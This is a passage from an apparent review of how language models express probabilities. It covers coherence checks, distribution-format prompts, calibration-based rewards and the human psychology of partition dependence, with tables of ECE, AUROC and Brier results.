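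| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, both under 2 points. DeepSeek's average was nearly as small, but its persistent gap was large because it was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently off on a few.

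Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap in log odds, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them, but much of Gemini's inconsistency would remain. A fixed correction wouldn't remove it either, because the size and direction of the gaps varied from item to item. The average direction also differed between models, with Haiku's direct answers higher than its combined ones and Gemini's lower.

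The average gaps were small for synthetic items that supplied every number, at most 0.055 for every model. The gaps were largest when a claim had several parts and its evidence was described in words, at 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

With only 83 cases, the intervals for the persistent gaps are wide, and Opus may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The reasoning settings also differed, with Grok on low, GLM and DeepSeek on high, and the others on medium.

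### Simple checks, accuracy and reasoning

The models did well on the simple checks. Each model's probabilities for the possible states typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%, even though each probability came from a separate call. Gemma-2-9b's totals for dice had been much further from 100%. Failures of the complement rule in models from 2024 therefore don't reliably predict how these models behave when the prompt contains the relevant evidence.

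In rare cases, a model states the component probabilities correctly but gets the combined probability wrong. One prompt gave counts for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked what share would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly. The older line made 54% of the batteries, and 79.1% of its slowly charged ones kept most of their capacity, compared with 38.6% for the newer line. The answer is therefore 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386, or 60.5%. DeepSeek gave each line's share and rate correctly in separate calls, but answered 67.35% when asked the question directly. That is the share that kept most of their capacity among the batteries technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line.

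Larger gaps went with less accurate direct answers in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus had only four. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful, because a program can calculate it without knowing the right answer and send doubtful cases to a person.

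The gap between a model's direct answer and its combined answer doesn't show which one to trust. When the two were more than 0.5 apart, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all cases, it was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with combined ones would usually not help.

Longer reasoning did not predict better coherence. The two models with the smallest gaps used the fewest tokens, but their training also differs from that of the other models. It is better to compare the same model's responses to the three wordings of one question, since the difficulty stays the same. In that comparison, the correlation between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to +0.13 across models, and none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero.

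This result concerns how long a model reasons, but whether it reasons at all can also matter. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemma-4-31B had to identify one of four fictional proteins from a single measurement. The correct probability for the most likely protein was 96.7%. Gemma gave 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it.

### Adding up subgroups

The rule of total probability also applies to populations. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of a country's adults support a policy, but that only 60% of those under 50 and 50% of the rest do. No mix of the two age groups could produce 70%. An earlier study of simulated survey respondents, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), checked for such conflicts in answers about abortion by dividing people by sex, race, education and religion.

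In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues (2026) split a population in two, then kept splitting each part. They asked frontier models for an estimate for each subgroup and combined these into one for the whole population. The estimates for the whole population often conflicted, depending on how finely they split it. The combined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the models' direct estimates, and using finer subgroups often brought them closer still. The researchers call this the "macro fallacy", and it persisted when they changed how they split the population and what they asked the models to estimate.

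Their explanation is that the models have relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating for the whole population. Averaging could also account for some of the improvement. If estimates for 16 equally large subgroups had independent errors of about 8 points each, the combined estimate would have an error of about 2 points. Comparing the combined estimate with the average of 16 direct estimates would help separate the two explanations.

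Jang and colleagues got a different result when they simulated individual people. Direct estimates were more accurate than simulated respondents for GPT-4o and three open models. On 24 further survey questions, the open models' distances from the real answers were 0.18 to 0.20 for direct estimates and 0.25 to 0.36 for simulated people. The two studies' results are compatible if subgroup estimates preserve percentages that are lost when each simulated person gives a single answer.

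### Why the studies disagree

Zhu and Griffiths found violations of simple probability rules in every model, while Potash found almost none. This is probably partly because Potash tested newer models and let them reason, whereas Zhu and Griffiths allowed only a number as the answer. Potash's prompts also contain the evidence, so separate calls can reach matching answers by doing the same calculation. With a question about the weather or politics in 2025, the model has nothing to calculate from, and two calls can easily start from different assumptions. Potash's results therefore don't show that the latest models would be coherent on open-ended forecasts.

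Potash and Wolf et al. both tested total probability, but they disagree about whether combining smaller estimates improves accuracy. The weights may explain the difference. The size of an age group or region is usually public, whereas Potash's models had to infer how likely each state was, and an error there distorts the combined answer even if the other estimates are right. Inferring these state probabilities was DeepSeek's main problem. On the items where its two answers differed most, its average error in log odds was 1.06 for the probabilities of the states and 0.63 for the probabilities given each state. Potash's items also had only two or three states, so independent errors were less able to cancel than they would be across a population's many subgroups.

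## Asking for probabilities over all the answers

A user can have the model rate the rival answers in the same response instead of combining separate estimates afterwards. A model that writes one answer and one number can put 98% on that answer without rating any alternative. Researchers first tried to reduce this overconfidence by asking for several guesses, and later by also requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%.

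### One question in three formats

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared three prompts, all of which told the model to reason step by step:

1. One answer with one number. The model gives its final answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Top-k. The model gives its k best guesses, two in this study, and the probability that each is correct. The prompt doesn't mention their total.
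3. A listed distribution. The model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities must sum to 1. If the question comes without options, the model proposes fewer than five answers of its own and adds "None of the above", a catch-all option for everything it didn't list.

In the second and third formats, the answer with the highest number counts as the model's answer, and that number is its confidence.

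One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what advertising regulators forbid. It has nine options, A to I, and option I says that adverts must not encourage unsafe practices, cause distress or fear, or give serious offence. These were the replies:

| Format | I | E | H | B | Each of the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 98% | – | – | – | – | 98% |
| Two guesses | 95% | – | 35% | – | – | 130% |
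| Distribution | 60% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 100% |

Only one option can be right, so 95% and 35% can't both be correct probabilities. In another illustration from the study, the two guesses total 110%, as 70% and 40% would. This can happen because the prompt asks about each guess without asking the model to compare them. A total below 100% would be fine in this format, since the rest is the probability of answers the model didn't list.

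The model had to correct its distribution to make it total 100%. It first gave the five weakest options 0%, then raised them to 5% each, found that the total was now 115%, and cut them to 2% each. This last correction left the top answer, option I, at 60%, although the required total already applied when the model chose that number.

If the right answer is I, the single number of 98% scores better on this question than 60% does, with a squared error of 0.0004 rather than 0.16. A lower probability can only score better over many questions, when the model gets some of them wrong.

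### Early results with several guesses

The top-k format is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. Tian and colleagues tested it in 2023 with one, two and four guesses. The table gives the ECE for each, in that order.

| Model | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 / 0.050 / 0.054 | 0.234 / 0.132 / 0.065 | 0.389 / 0.361 / 0.203 |
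| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.025 / 0.041 | 0.201 / 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.350 / 0.315 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.265 / 0.207 / 0.151 | 0.440 / 0.450 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.049 / 0.072 | 0.204 / 0.134 / 0.048 | 0.345 / 0.359 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.071 / 0.060 / 0.069 | 0.196 / 0.153 / 0.105 | 0.386 / 0.340 / 0.231 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for every model on the science questions and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, it worsened calibration for GPT-4 and Claude 1. Both were already close to calibrated there with a single guess, so the extra guesses probably made them underconfident.

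*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared top-k with other prompts on GPT-3.5. Over five question sets, top-k had an average ECE of 0.178, against 0.250 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one confidence score. Its average AUROC was also better, at 0.652 against 0.564. The most important exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where top-k had an ECE of 0.196 and the reasoning prompt 0.101. The top-k prompt didn't ask for any working, and GPT-3.5 got only 22.8% of the problems right with it, compared with 80.3% when it reasoned first.

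A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. On the same problems, GPT-4 with reasoning was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer, which gave it an ECE of only 0.064.

Xiong and colleagues also built distributions from top-k replies without using the stated numbers. GPT-4 answered each question five times, and software looked only at the order of the guesses. It then chose probabilities, totalling 1, that best explained those orders under this rule:

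P(u ranks ahead of v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

The average ECE over six question sets was 0.069, compared with 0.120 for the share of samples that agreed with the answer. AUROC hardly differed, at 0.676 and 0.669.

### Requiring a total of 100%

Wang and colleagues tested the three formats in November 2025 on five question sets. Three were multiple choice: MedQA, with 1,273 medical exam questions; MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions on many subjects; and MedXpertQA, with 2,450 much harder medical questions. The other two had no listed options. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the researchers used 1,000 without the supporting passages. MedCaseReasoning questions require a diagnosis, and the researchers kept the 644 cases that GPT-5 could solve. For commercial models, they used at most 1,000 questions from each set. Another language model marked the open answers against the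 key.

These are the averages for the strongest and weakest of the four models in their main comparison:

| Model and format | Accuracy, listed options | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, open questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one number | 72.0% | 0.648 | 0.263 | 67.2% | 0.679 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 71.3% | 0.734 | 0.178 | 64.8% | 0.705 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 71.4% | 0.760 | 0.136 | 66.9% | 0.718 | 0.100 |
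| Qwen3-4B, one number | 53.5% | 0.658 | 0.425 | 30.3% | 0.645 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B, two guesses | 54.5% | 0.655 | 0.393 | 31.0% | 0.640 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 54.5% | 0.670 | 0.202 | 32.4% | 0.681 | 0.331 |

Asking for a distribution cut ECE by roughly half or more, with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC also rose, by 0.112 for GPT-4.1 on listed options but only 0.012 for Qwen3-4B. Even with a distribution, Qwen3-4B was badly overconfident on the open questions.

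The averages combine very different results. The last column of the table below again gives the Brier score from stating the model's overall accuracy as the probability for every answer, which would require knowing that accuracy in advance.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, one number | ECE, distribution | Brier, one number | Brier, distribution | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.0% | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
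| MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | 0.172 | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.0% | 0.564 | 0.290 | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.240 |
| HotpotQA | 68.2% | 0.290 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.208 | 0.217 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 65.5% | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.284 | 0.211 | 0.226 |

About 70% of the improvement in GPT-4.1's average ECE on listed options came from MedXpertQA, where the single numbers were far too high. The distribution was still overconfident there and scored worse than the constant. It beat the constant by a wide margin only on MMLU-Pro.

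The study mostly evaluates a distribution by its highest probability. For Qwen3-4B, it also reports the Brier score summed over all the options, which ranges from 0 to 2 (lower is better). Giving equal probability to each of n options always scores 1 − 1/n, which is below 1. Qwen3-4B scored 0.387 on MedQA and 0.452 on MMLU-Pro, but 1.190 on MedXpertQA, which has the hardest questions. It would have scored better there by giving every option equal probability.

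The gains were smaller for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Over the five sets, its average ECE was 0.154 when it gave one number, 0.143 when it gave two guesses and 0.104 when it gave a distribution. AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.778. The study includes no models from 2026, which may have less overconfidence to correct.

A distribution also takes more text than a single number, but it can still save computation for someone who samples many replies and combines them. On MMLU-Pro, asking for distributions matched the best Brier score of the strongest other method with about a sixth of the computation.

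### What each part of the prompt contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the distribution prompt one at a time. They also tried dropping the required total and having software normalise the ratings afterwards. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1, listed options | GPT-4.1, open | Qwen3-4B, listed options | Qwen3-4B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.136 / 0.760 | 0.100 / 0.718 | 0.202 / 0.670 | 0.331 / 0.681 |
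| No catch-all | – | 0.126 / 0.688 | – | 0.501 / 0.597 |
| No required total | 0.223 / 0.680 | 0.175 / 0.733 | 0.391 / 0.629 | 0.435 / 0.693 |
| No required total, normalised afterwards | 0.109 / 0.750 | 0.125 / 0.674 | 0.145 / 0.645 | 0.302 / 0.636 |

The catch-all option mattered most for the smaller model. Without it, a model has to divide 100% among the answers it listed, even when the right answer isn't one of them. On HotpotQA, both models generally listed more candidates and assigned more probability to "None of the above" when their top answer had a low probability, though the pattern was uneven. The next section looks more broadly at how much probabilities depend on which options are listed.

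Calibration got much worse when the model's probabilities did not have to add up to a set total, so listing the alternatives is not enough. Normalising the probabilities afterwards in software recovered the loss and sometimes gave a lower ECE than having the model normalise them itself. But this advantage came from the hardest question sets. For GPT-4.1 on MedXpertQA, ECE was 0.115 with software normalisation and 0.290 with the model's own. On MMLU-Pro, the model's own normalisation did better, with an ECE of 0.045 compared with 0.129 for software. Wang and colleagues explain that the model rates many options about equally on very hard questions, so dividing by the total produces low probabilities, which happen to match its low accuracy.

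More detailed instructions did not have the same effect as asking for a distribution. A longer prompt from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tells a model to consider alternative approaches and reasons for doubt. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.301 on HotpotQA and 0.349 on MedCaseReasoning, slightly worse than with the short prompt that asks for one number.

### Lower numbers or better judgment

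The main objection to these results is that requiring probabilities to sum to 100% can reduce ECE just by lowering the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model states 95% for every answer and is right 60% of the time. Multiplying each number by two thirds gives 63% and reduces ECE from 0.35 to 0.03, but the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is still 0.5. Sharing 100% among several answers could have the same effect, because any probability given to the other answers leaves less for the top one.

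If the format mainly lowers the stated probabilities, it should worsen calibration where they were already about right. This happened on MedQA, the easiest set, where GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073 and that of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, rose from 0.029 to 0.096.

AUROC provides a separate check because lowering every number by the same proportion leaves it unchanged. For Qwen3-4B on listed options, ECE fell by half and AUROC barely moved, so the improvement came mostly from lower numbers. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, which uniform lowering can't explain. It had already reached 0.734 with two guesses, so considering one alternative accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Some of the rise may also come from finer numbers, which separate answers that had shared the same confidence.

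Normalising afterwards can also improve AUROC, because it lowers some numbers more than others. Suppose a model gives 90% to its top answer on two questions, and the only alternative gets 10% on one and 80% on the other. Dividing each rating by the total leaves the first top answer at 90% but cuts the second to 53%, so the alternative's rating helps show which answer to doubt. On listed options, dividing GPT-4.1's ratings this way raised its AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750, close to the 0.760 it reached when it did the normalising itself. The benefit there seems to come mainly from having ratings for the alternatives, rather than from having the model normalise them.

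On open questions the pattern reversed. For both models, the top number was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher AUROC) without a required total, and dividing the ratings afterwards lowered AUROC considerably. This may be because the model chooses how many alternative answers to write, so the total partly reflects the length of its list. The required total still improved calibration on these questions.

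A stricter comparison would first correct the single numbers for general overconfidence. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023, using a fifth of the questions to fit one setting that made all of a model's confidences more or less extreme. For GPT-4 on science questions, the correction lowered ECE from 0.201 to 0.084 with one guess, but left it nearly unchanged with four, at 0.056 before and 0.059 after. The corrected Brier score was better with one guess, at 0.165 against 0.185 with four. GPT-4's answers may have differed between the two prompts, so accuracy could explain part of that gap. Someone with about 200 marked questions could still have obtained much of the calibration benefit by rescaling single numbers, whereas asking for more answers requires no answer key.

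### Rewarding honest confidence

Prompts work with a model as it is, but training can change how it chooses its numbers. The usual reward for reasoning models is y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence c:

reward = y − (c − y)²

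A right answer at 100% earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% costs 1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is right. It then earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

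The first term, y, is necessary because with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0%. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score wouldn't work, even though the logarithmic score is strictly proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%, would score 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated as 0%, would score zero.

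Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They supplied passages with each question but left out some of the necessary information in two thirds of cases. They compared their reward with the usual one:

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Usual | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
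| Six other question sets | Usual | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other question sets | Calibration | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The gain in AUROC means that the training did more than lower the stated probabilities. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The researchers also checked coherence by sampling several answers to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. The total should be at most 1 if only one answer can be right. After training with the calibration reward, the totals on HotpotQA clustered around 1. On unfamiliar question sets, they were still too high but closer to 1 than after the usual training. The model gave each confidence in a separate run and the reward did not depend on the total, so better calibration had made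 the answers more coherent without the model adjusting its confidences to add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues applied the same reward to all three formats, with a fixed reward of −1 for any distribution that didn't total 1. These are the ECEs for Qwen3-4B after training on HotpotQA:

| Test | One number | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 |

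When the test questions resembled the training questions, the format made little difference. On the unfamiliar diagnoses, asking for a distribution gave much better calibration than asking for one number, but the AUROC was almost the same (0.644 versus 0.646). Asking for two guesses gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.677.

### Where listing alternatives does harm

All of these formats assume that the model can think of plausible alternatives. A worked mathematics problem usually leads to one answer, and any other answer would need its own chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with Qwen3-4B:

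| Format | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 73.4% | 0.741 | 0.239 |
| Two guesses | 68.4% | 0.774 | 0.281 |
| Distribution | 67.0% | 0.653 | 0.305 |
| One number, after training | 73.7% | 0.776 | 0.229 |
| Two guesses, after training | 72.9% | 0.786 | 0.201 |
| Distribution, after training | 74.0% | 0.775 | 0.205 |

Without training, asking the model for a distribution instead of one answer lowered accuracy by more than 6 points and gave worse results on every measure. Training with the calibration reward on 2,359 other mathematics problems eliminated these losses. A user who can't train the model is better off asking for one answer to problems like these.

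### Rating the rivals separately

A distribution written in one response also hides any conflict between the model's judgments, because the model can always make the numbers total 100% by arithmetic. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) make this point in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 answered that a certain mufti of Tunisia served for two years, while the answer key has three. When the researchers asked about each number of years from 1 to 10 in a separate call, GPT-4.1 gave 100% to eight of them and 80% to the other two.

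They attribute this to suggestibility. If a model knows little about a subject, the mere appearance of a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in that claim. They assume that this inflates the ratings of all the rival answers by about the same factor, so that dividing by the total cancels it. Their method, DINCO, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes several rival answers.
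2. The model rates each answer in a separate call.
3. A small language model compares the answers in meaning. Rivals that repeat each other count for less, as do rivals that don't contradict the main answer.
4. Software divides the main answer's rating by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller, and averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with it.

In another example, "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" together count as roughly one rival answer. In the mufti example, the weighted total was 9.56, so the confidence in "two" fell from 100% to 10% before the final averaging.

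In tests with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the totals tended to be higher when the model had answered wrongly. A high total is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, and a prompt that requires the probabilities to sum to 100% removes that sign.

Dividing by the total also improved discrimination. On trivia questions, the single numbers stated by four small open-weight models had an average ECE of 0.303 and AUROC of 0.75. Division, before any averaging with sampled answers, lowered ECE to 0.188 and raised AUROC to 0.82. The higher AUROC is evidence that the models' ratings of rival answers contain information about which answers to doubt.

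The results for larger models were less consistent. These are from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for frontier models. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses with a number each | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
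| DINCO with stated probabilities | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

DINCO was better than sampling on both measures when it used token probabilities. With stated probabilities it was still better calibrated, but worse at ranking the answers, especially for GPT-4.1. The ranking may be worse because, as in the mufti example, a model can give nearly every rival 100%. Dividing by the total then does little more than count the rivals, and many questions end up with similar confidence.

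DINCO can also rate individual claims in longer texts. On claims from biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote, ECE was 0.433 for the model's own token-based ratings, 0.162 for sampling and 0.076 for DINCO. AUROC was about 0.77 for both sampling and DINCO. On trivia, DINCO needed 32% more computation than sampling ten answers, but even sampling 100 answers didn't match it.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin conclude that separate ratings work better than a joint prompt. Their joint prompt asked for ten guesses but left out reasoning and a required total, two of the features that distinguish the distribution format of Wang and colleagues. The two studies also used different questions, so we can't tell from them which method is better calibrated. The distribution is much simpler for a user who sees only the model's text, because it needs one call and no second model.

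## How the choice of options moves the probabilities

When a model spreads 100% over a list of options, the probability it gives an event can depend on how the other options are listed. Suppose a person knows nothing about a device except that it might show "six". If the list is {six, not six}, the person has no reason to favour either option and may give each 1/2. If the list names every number from 1 to 6, the same reasoning gives "six" 1/6. Both sets of answers total 100%, so checking the totals doesn't reveal the conflict.

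Psychologists studied this problem in people long before anyone asked a language model for a probability. Their theories predict when the probabilities given in separate answers will total more than 100%.

### Support theory and a rival explanation

In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), a judged probability belongs to a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

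P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the parts of an event, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support. "The flight will be late" may bring only bad weather to mind, while "the flight will be late because of weather, a technical fault, a missing crew or something else" mentions causes that a person might have overlooked. If A is the same event as "A₁ or A₂", then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

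Unpacking an event therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Under this formula, the probabilities of an event and its complement always total 100%, because both have the same denominator. The probabilities of three or more options can total more than 100% if each is judged separately. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are equally strong candidates for a job, each with a support of 1. Someone asked only about Dana compares her with "not Dana". That phrase covers Eli and Fay without naming them, so its support might be 1.5 instead of 2. Dana then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Separate questions about Eli and Fay also give 40% each, so the three candidates total 120%. If each question had named both rivals, each candidate would have got 1/3.

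Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the same pattern by random error. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event occurred, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

P(A) + d − 2d × P(A)

For two complementary outcomes, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1 on average. For n mutually exclusive outcomes, the estimates add up to (n − 1)d more, on average, than the estimate for "any of them". With three equally likely outcomes and d = 0.1, the average estimate is 36.7% for each outcome and the total is 110%. An advantage of this account is that it derives the correct total for two complements, whereas support theory has to assume it.

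The average estimate also equals (1 − 2d) × P(A) + 2d × ½, which is a weighted average of the true probability and 50%. So in this account, noise pulls every yes/no judgment towards 50%.

### A pull towards equal shares

On a longer list, the pull is towards a smaller number. According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005), people typically start by dividing the probability equally among the listed events and then adjust too little for what they know. This is called partition dependence. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mix of the support for an event and an equal-chances starting point. A simple version for a list of n options is

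judged probability = (1 − w) × probability from the evidence + w × (1/n)

The weight w is the strength of the pull. With w = 0.3, the length of the list has these effects:

| Options on the list | Outcome that the evidence puts at 60% | Outcome that the evidence puts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 45% | 6.5% |

A yes/no question is a list of two options, so a pull toward an even split moves its answers toward 50%. Suppose the evidence puts each of ten outcomes at 10%, and the pull moves each answer 30% of the way to an even split. If someone asks about each outcome separately, the model answers 22% every time, for a total of 220%. If all ten are on one list, it gives each 10%, because that is already the even split. Separate questions can reveal the pull through a total above 100%, but a distribution over one list adds up to 100% even when the pull has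 distorted it.

The size of the effect in people varies a good deal. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. These experiments suggest a list of options through the wording of a question, rather than showing people the list. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, while "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" suggests seven. In the original experiment on such questions, 19% of answers matched an equal split across the longer list when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 49% when it suggested the longer list.

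Ding and Feldman gave one type of wording to 300 Americans and the other to 303. Each cell below gives the result for the two-way wording, then for the wording that suggests a longer list.

| Event | Equal share | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% | 32% / 27% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 28% / 25% |
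| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 20% / 18% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 57% / 67% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 48% |

The averages moved in the predicted direction every time, including for the weekday question, where the longer list makes the equal share larger. But the difference for IBM could easily be chance. Dividing each change in the average by the change in the equal share gives a rough estimate of w, which ranges from 0.04 for IBM to 0.47 for the weekday question. People answering the job question had read part of a reference describing the applicant as bright and hardworking, so having some relevant knowledge doesn't remove the effect.

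When people chose between a sure $10 and a bet on IBM, the wording made no clear difference. 21% took the bet with the two-way wording and 24% with the other. In the original 2003 study, the shares were 23% and 11%. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, judges the replication successful overall but notes that most effects were smaller than in the original. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, partition dependence persists when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of one number.

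### A probability for every interval

A pull towards equal shares can also be useful if people are overconfident. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the possible values of a quantity into intervals and had people give each one a probability, with a required total of 100%. They used these answers to calculate a range that held 90% of the probability, then compared it with the range people gave when asked directly for one they were 90% sure of. The last two columns show how often each range contained the true value.

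| Quantity | People | Range given directly | Range from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The distributions did better because they covered more values. For the presidents, their ranges were 36 years wide on average, compared with 18 years for the ranges stated directly. The middle of the range was no closer to the truth in any of the experiments.

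People in the Washington experiment also saw different lists, which covered a range of either 100°F or 200°F and divided it into either ten or twenty intervals. On average, they gave some probability to 4.2 intervals when there were ten and 6.4 when there were twenty. That is less than twice as many, and the width of their 90% ranges depended on how the list was divided.

Adding implausible values had no such effect. When every interval was 10°F wide, extending the list from 100°F to 200°F left the average 90% range at about 33°F. The range would have widened if people had strictly leaned towards giving every option an equal share. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people largely ignore options they consider impossible, such as −60°F in Washington.

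Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that the wider ranges may be an artefact, because people who see a row of empty boxes may feel obliged to fill most of them, even those for outcomes they consider impossible. To test this, they measured confidence in the same way whether or not someone had filled in a distribution. In one study, football fans predicted how many points a team would score, and some then gave a distribution over eight score ranges. Everyone then rated their confidence that the prediction was within 5 points, estimated the chance of this, and chose whether to bet on it.

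In ten studies by Hu and Simmons, giving a distribution usually increased people's confidence and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce confidence. They suggest that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to reproduce a finding by Haran and colleagues that people who had given distributions later gave wider ranges when asked for them directly.

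The two sets of results are compatible, because a format can produce wider ranges without making people less sure of their best guess. The same may be true of a language model. Its top answer may get 98% alone but 60% on a list because the other entries need a share of the probability. If 60% is closer to the model's accuracy, it is more useful, whatever caused the change. But the model might not be any less confident if someone then asked about its top answer separately.

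### Three labels judged separately

Li and colleagues tested for two of these human patterns in September 2026. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the label described whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the other 60, it described whether passages from a medical study supported the answer "yes", supported "no", or left the question open. Every question repeated the label definitions and stated that only one label applied.

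They asked about each label in three ways: whether it was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "either Y or Z", which is the same event as "not X". Whatever the right labels are, coherent answers must average 33.3% for the first wording and 66.7% for the other two. These were the actual averages:

| Source of the probabilities | "X" | "Not X" | "Either Y or Z" | Total for three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
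| Jev | 38.0% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token | 23.8% | 49.8% | 43.5% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 34.2% | 71.3% | Not tested | 1.03 |

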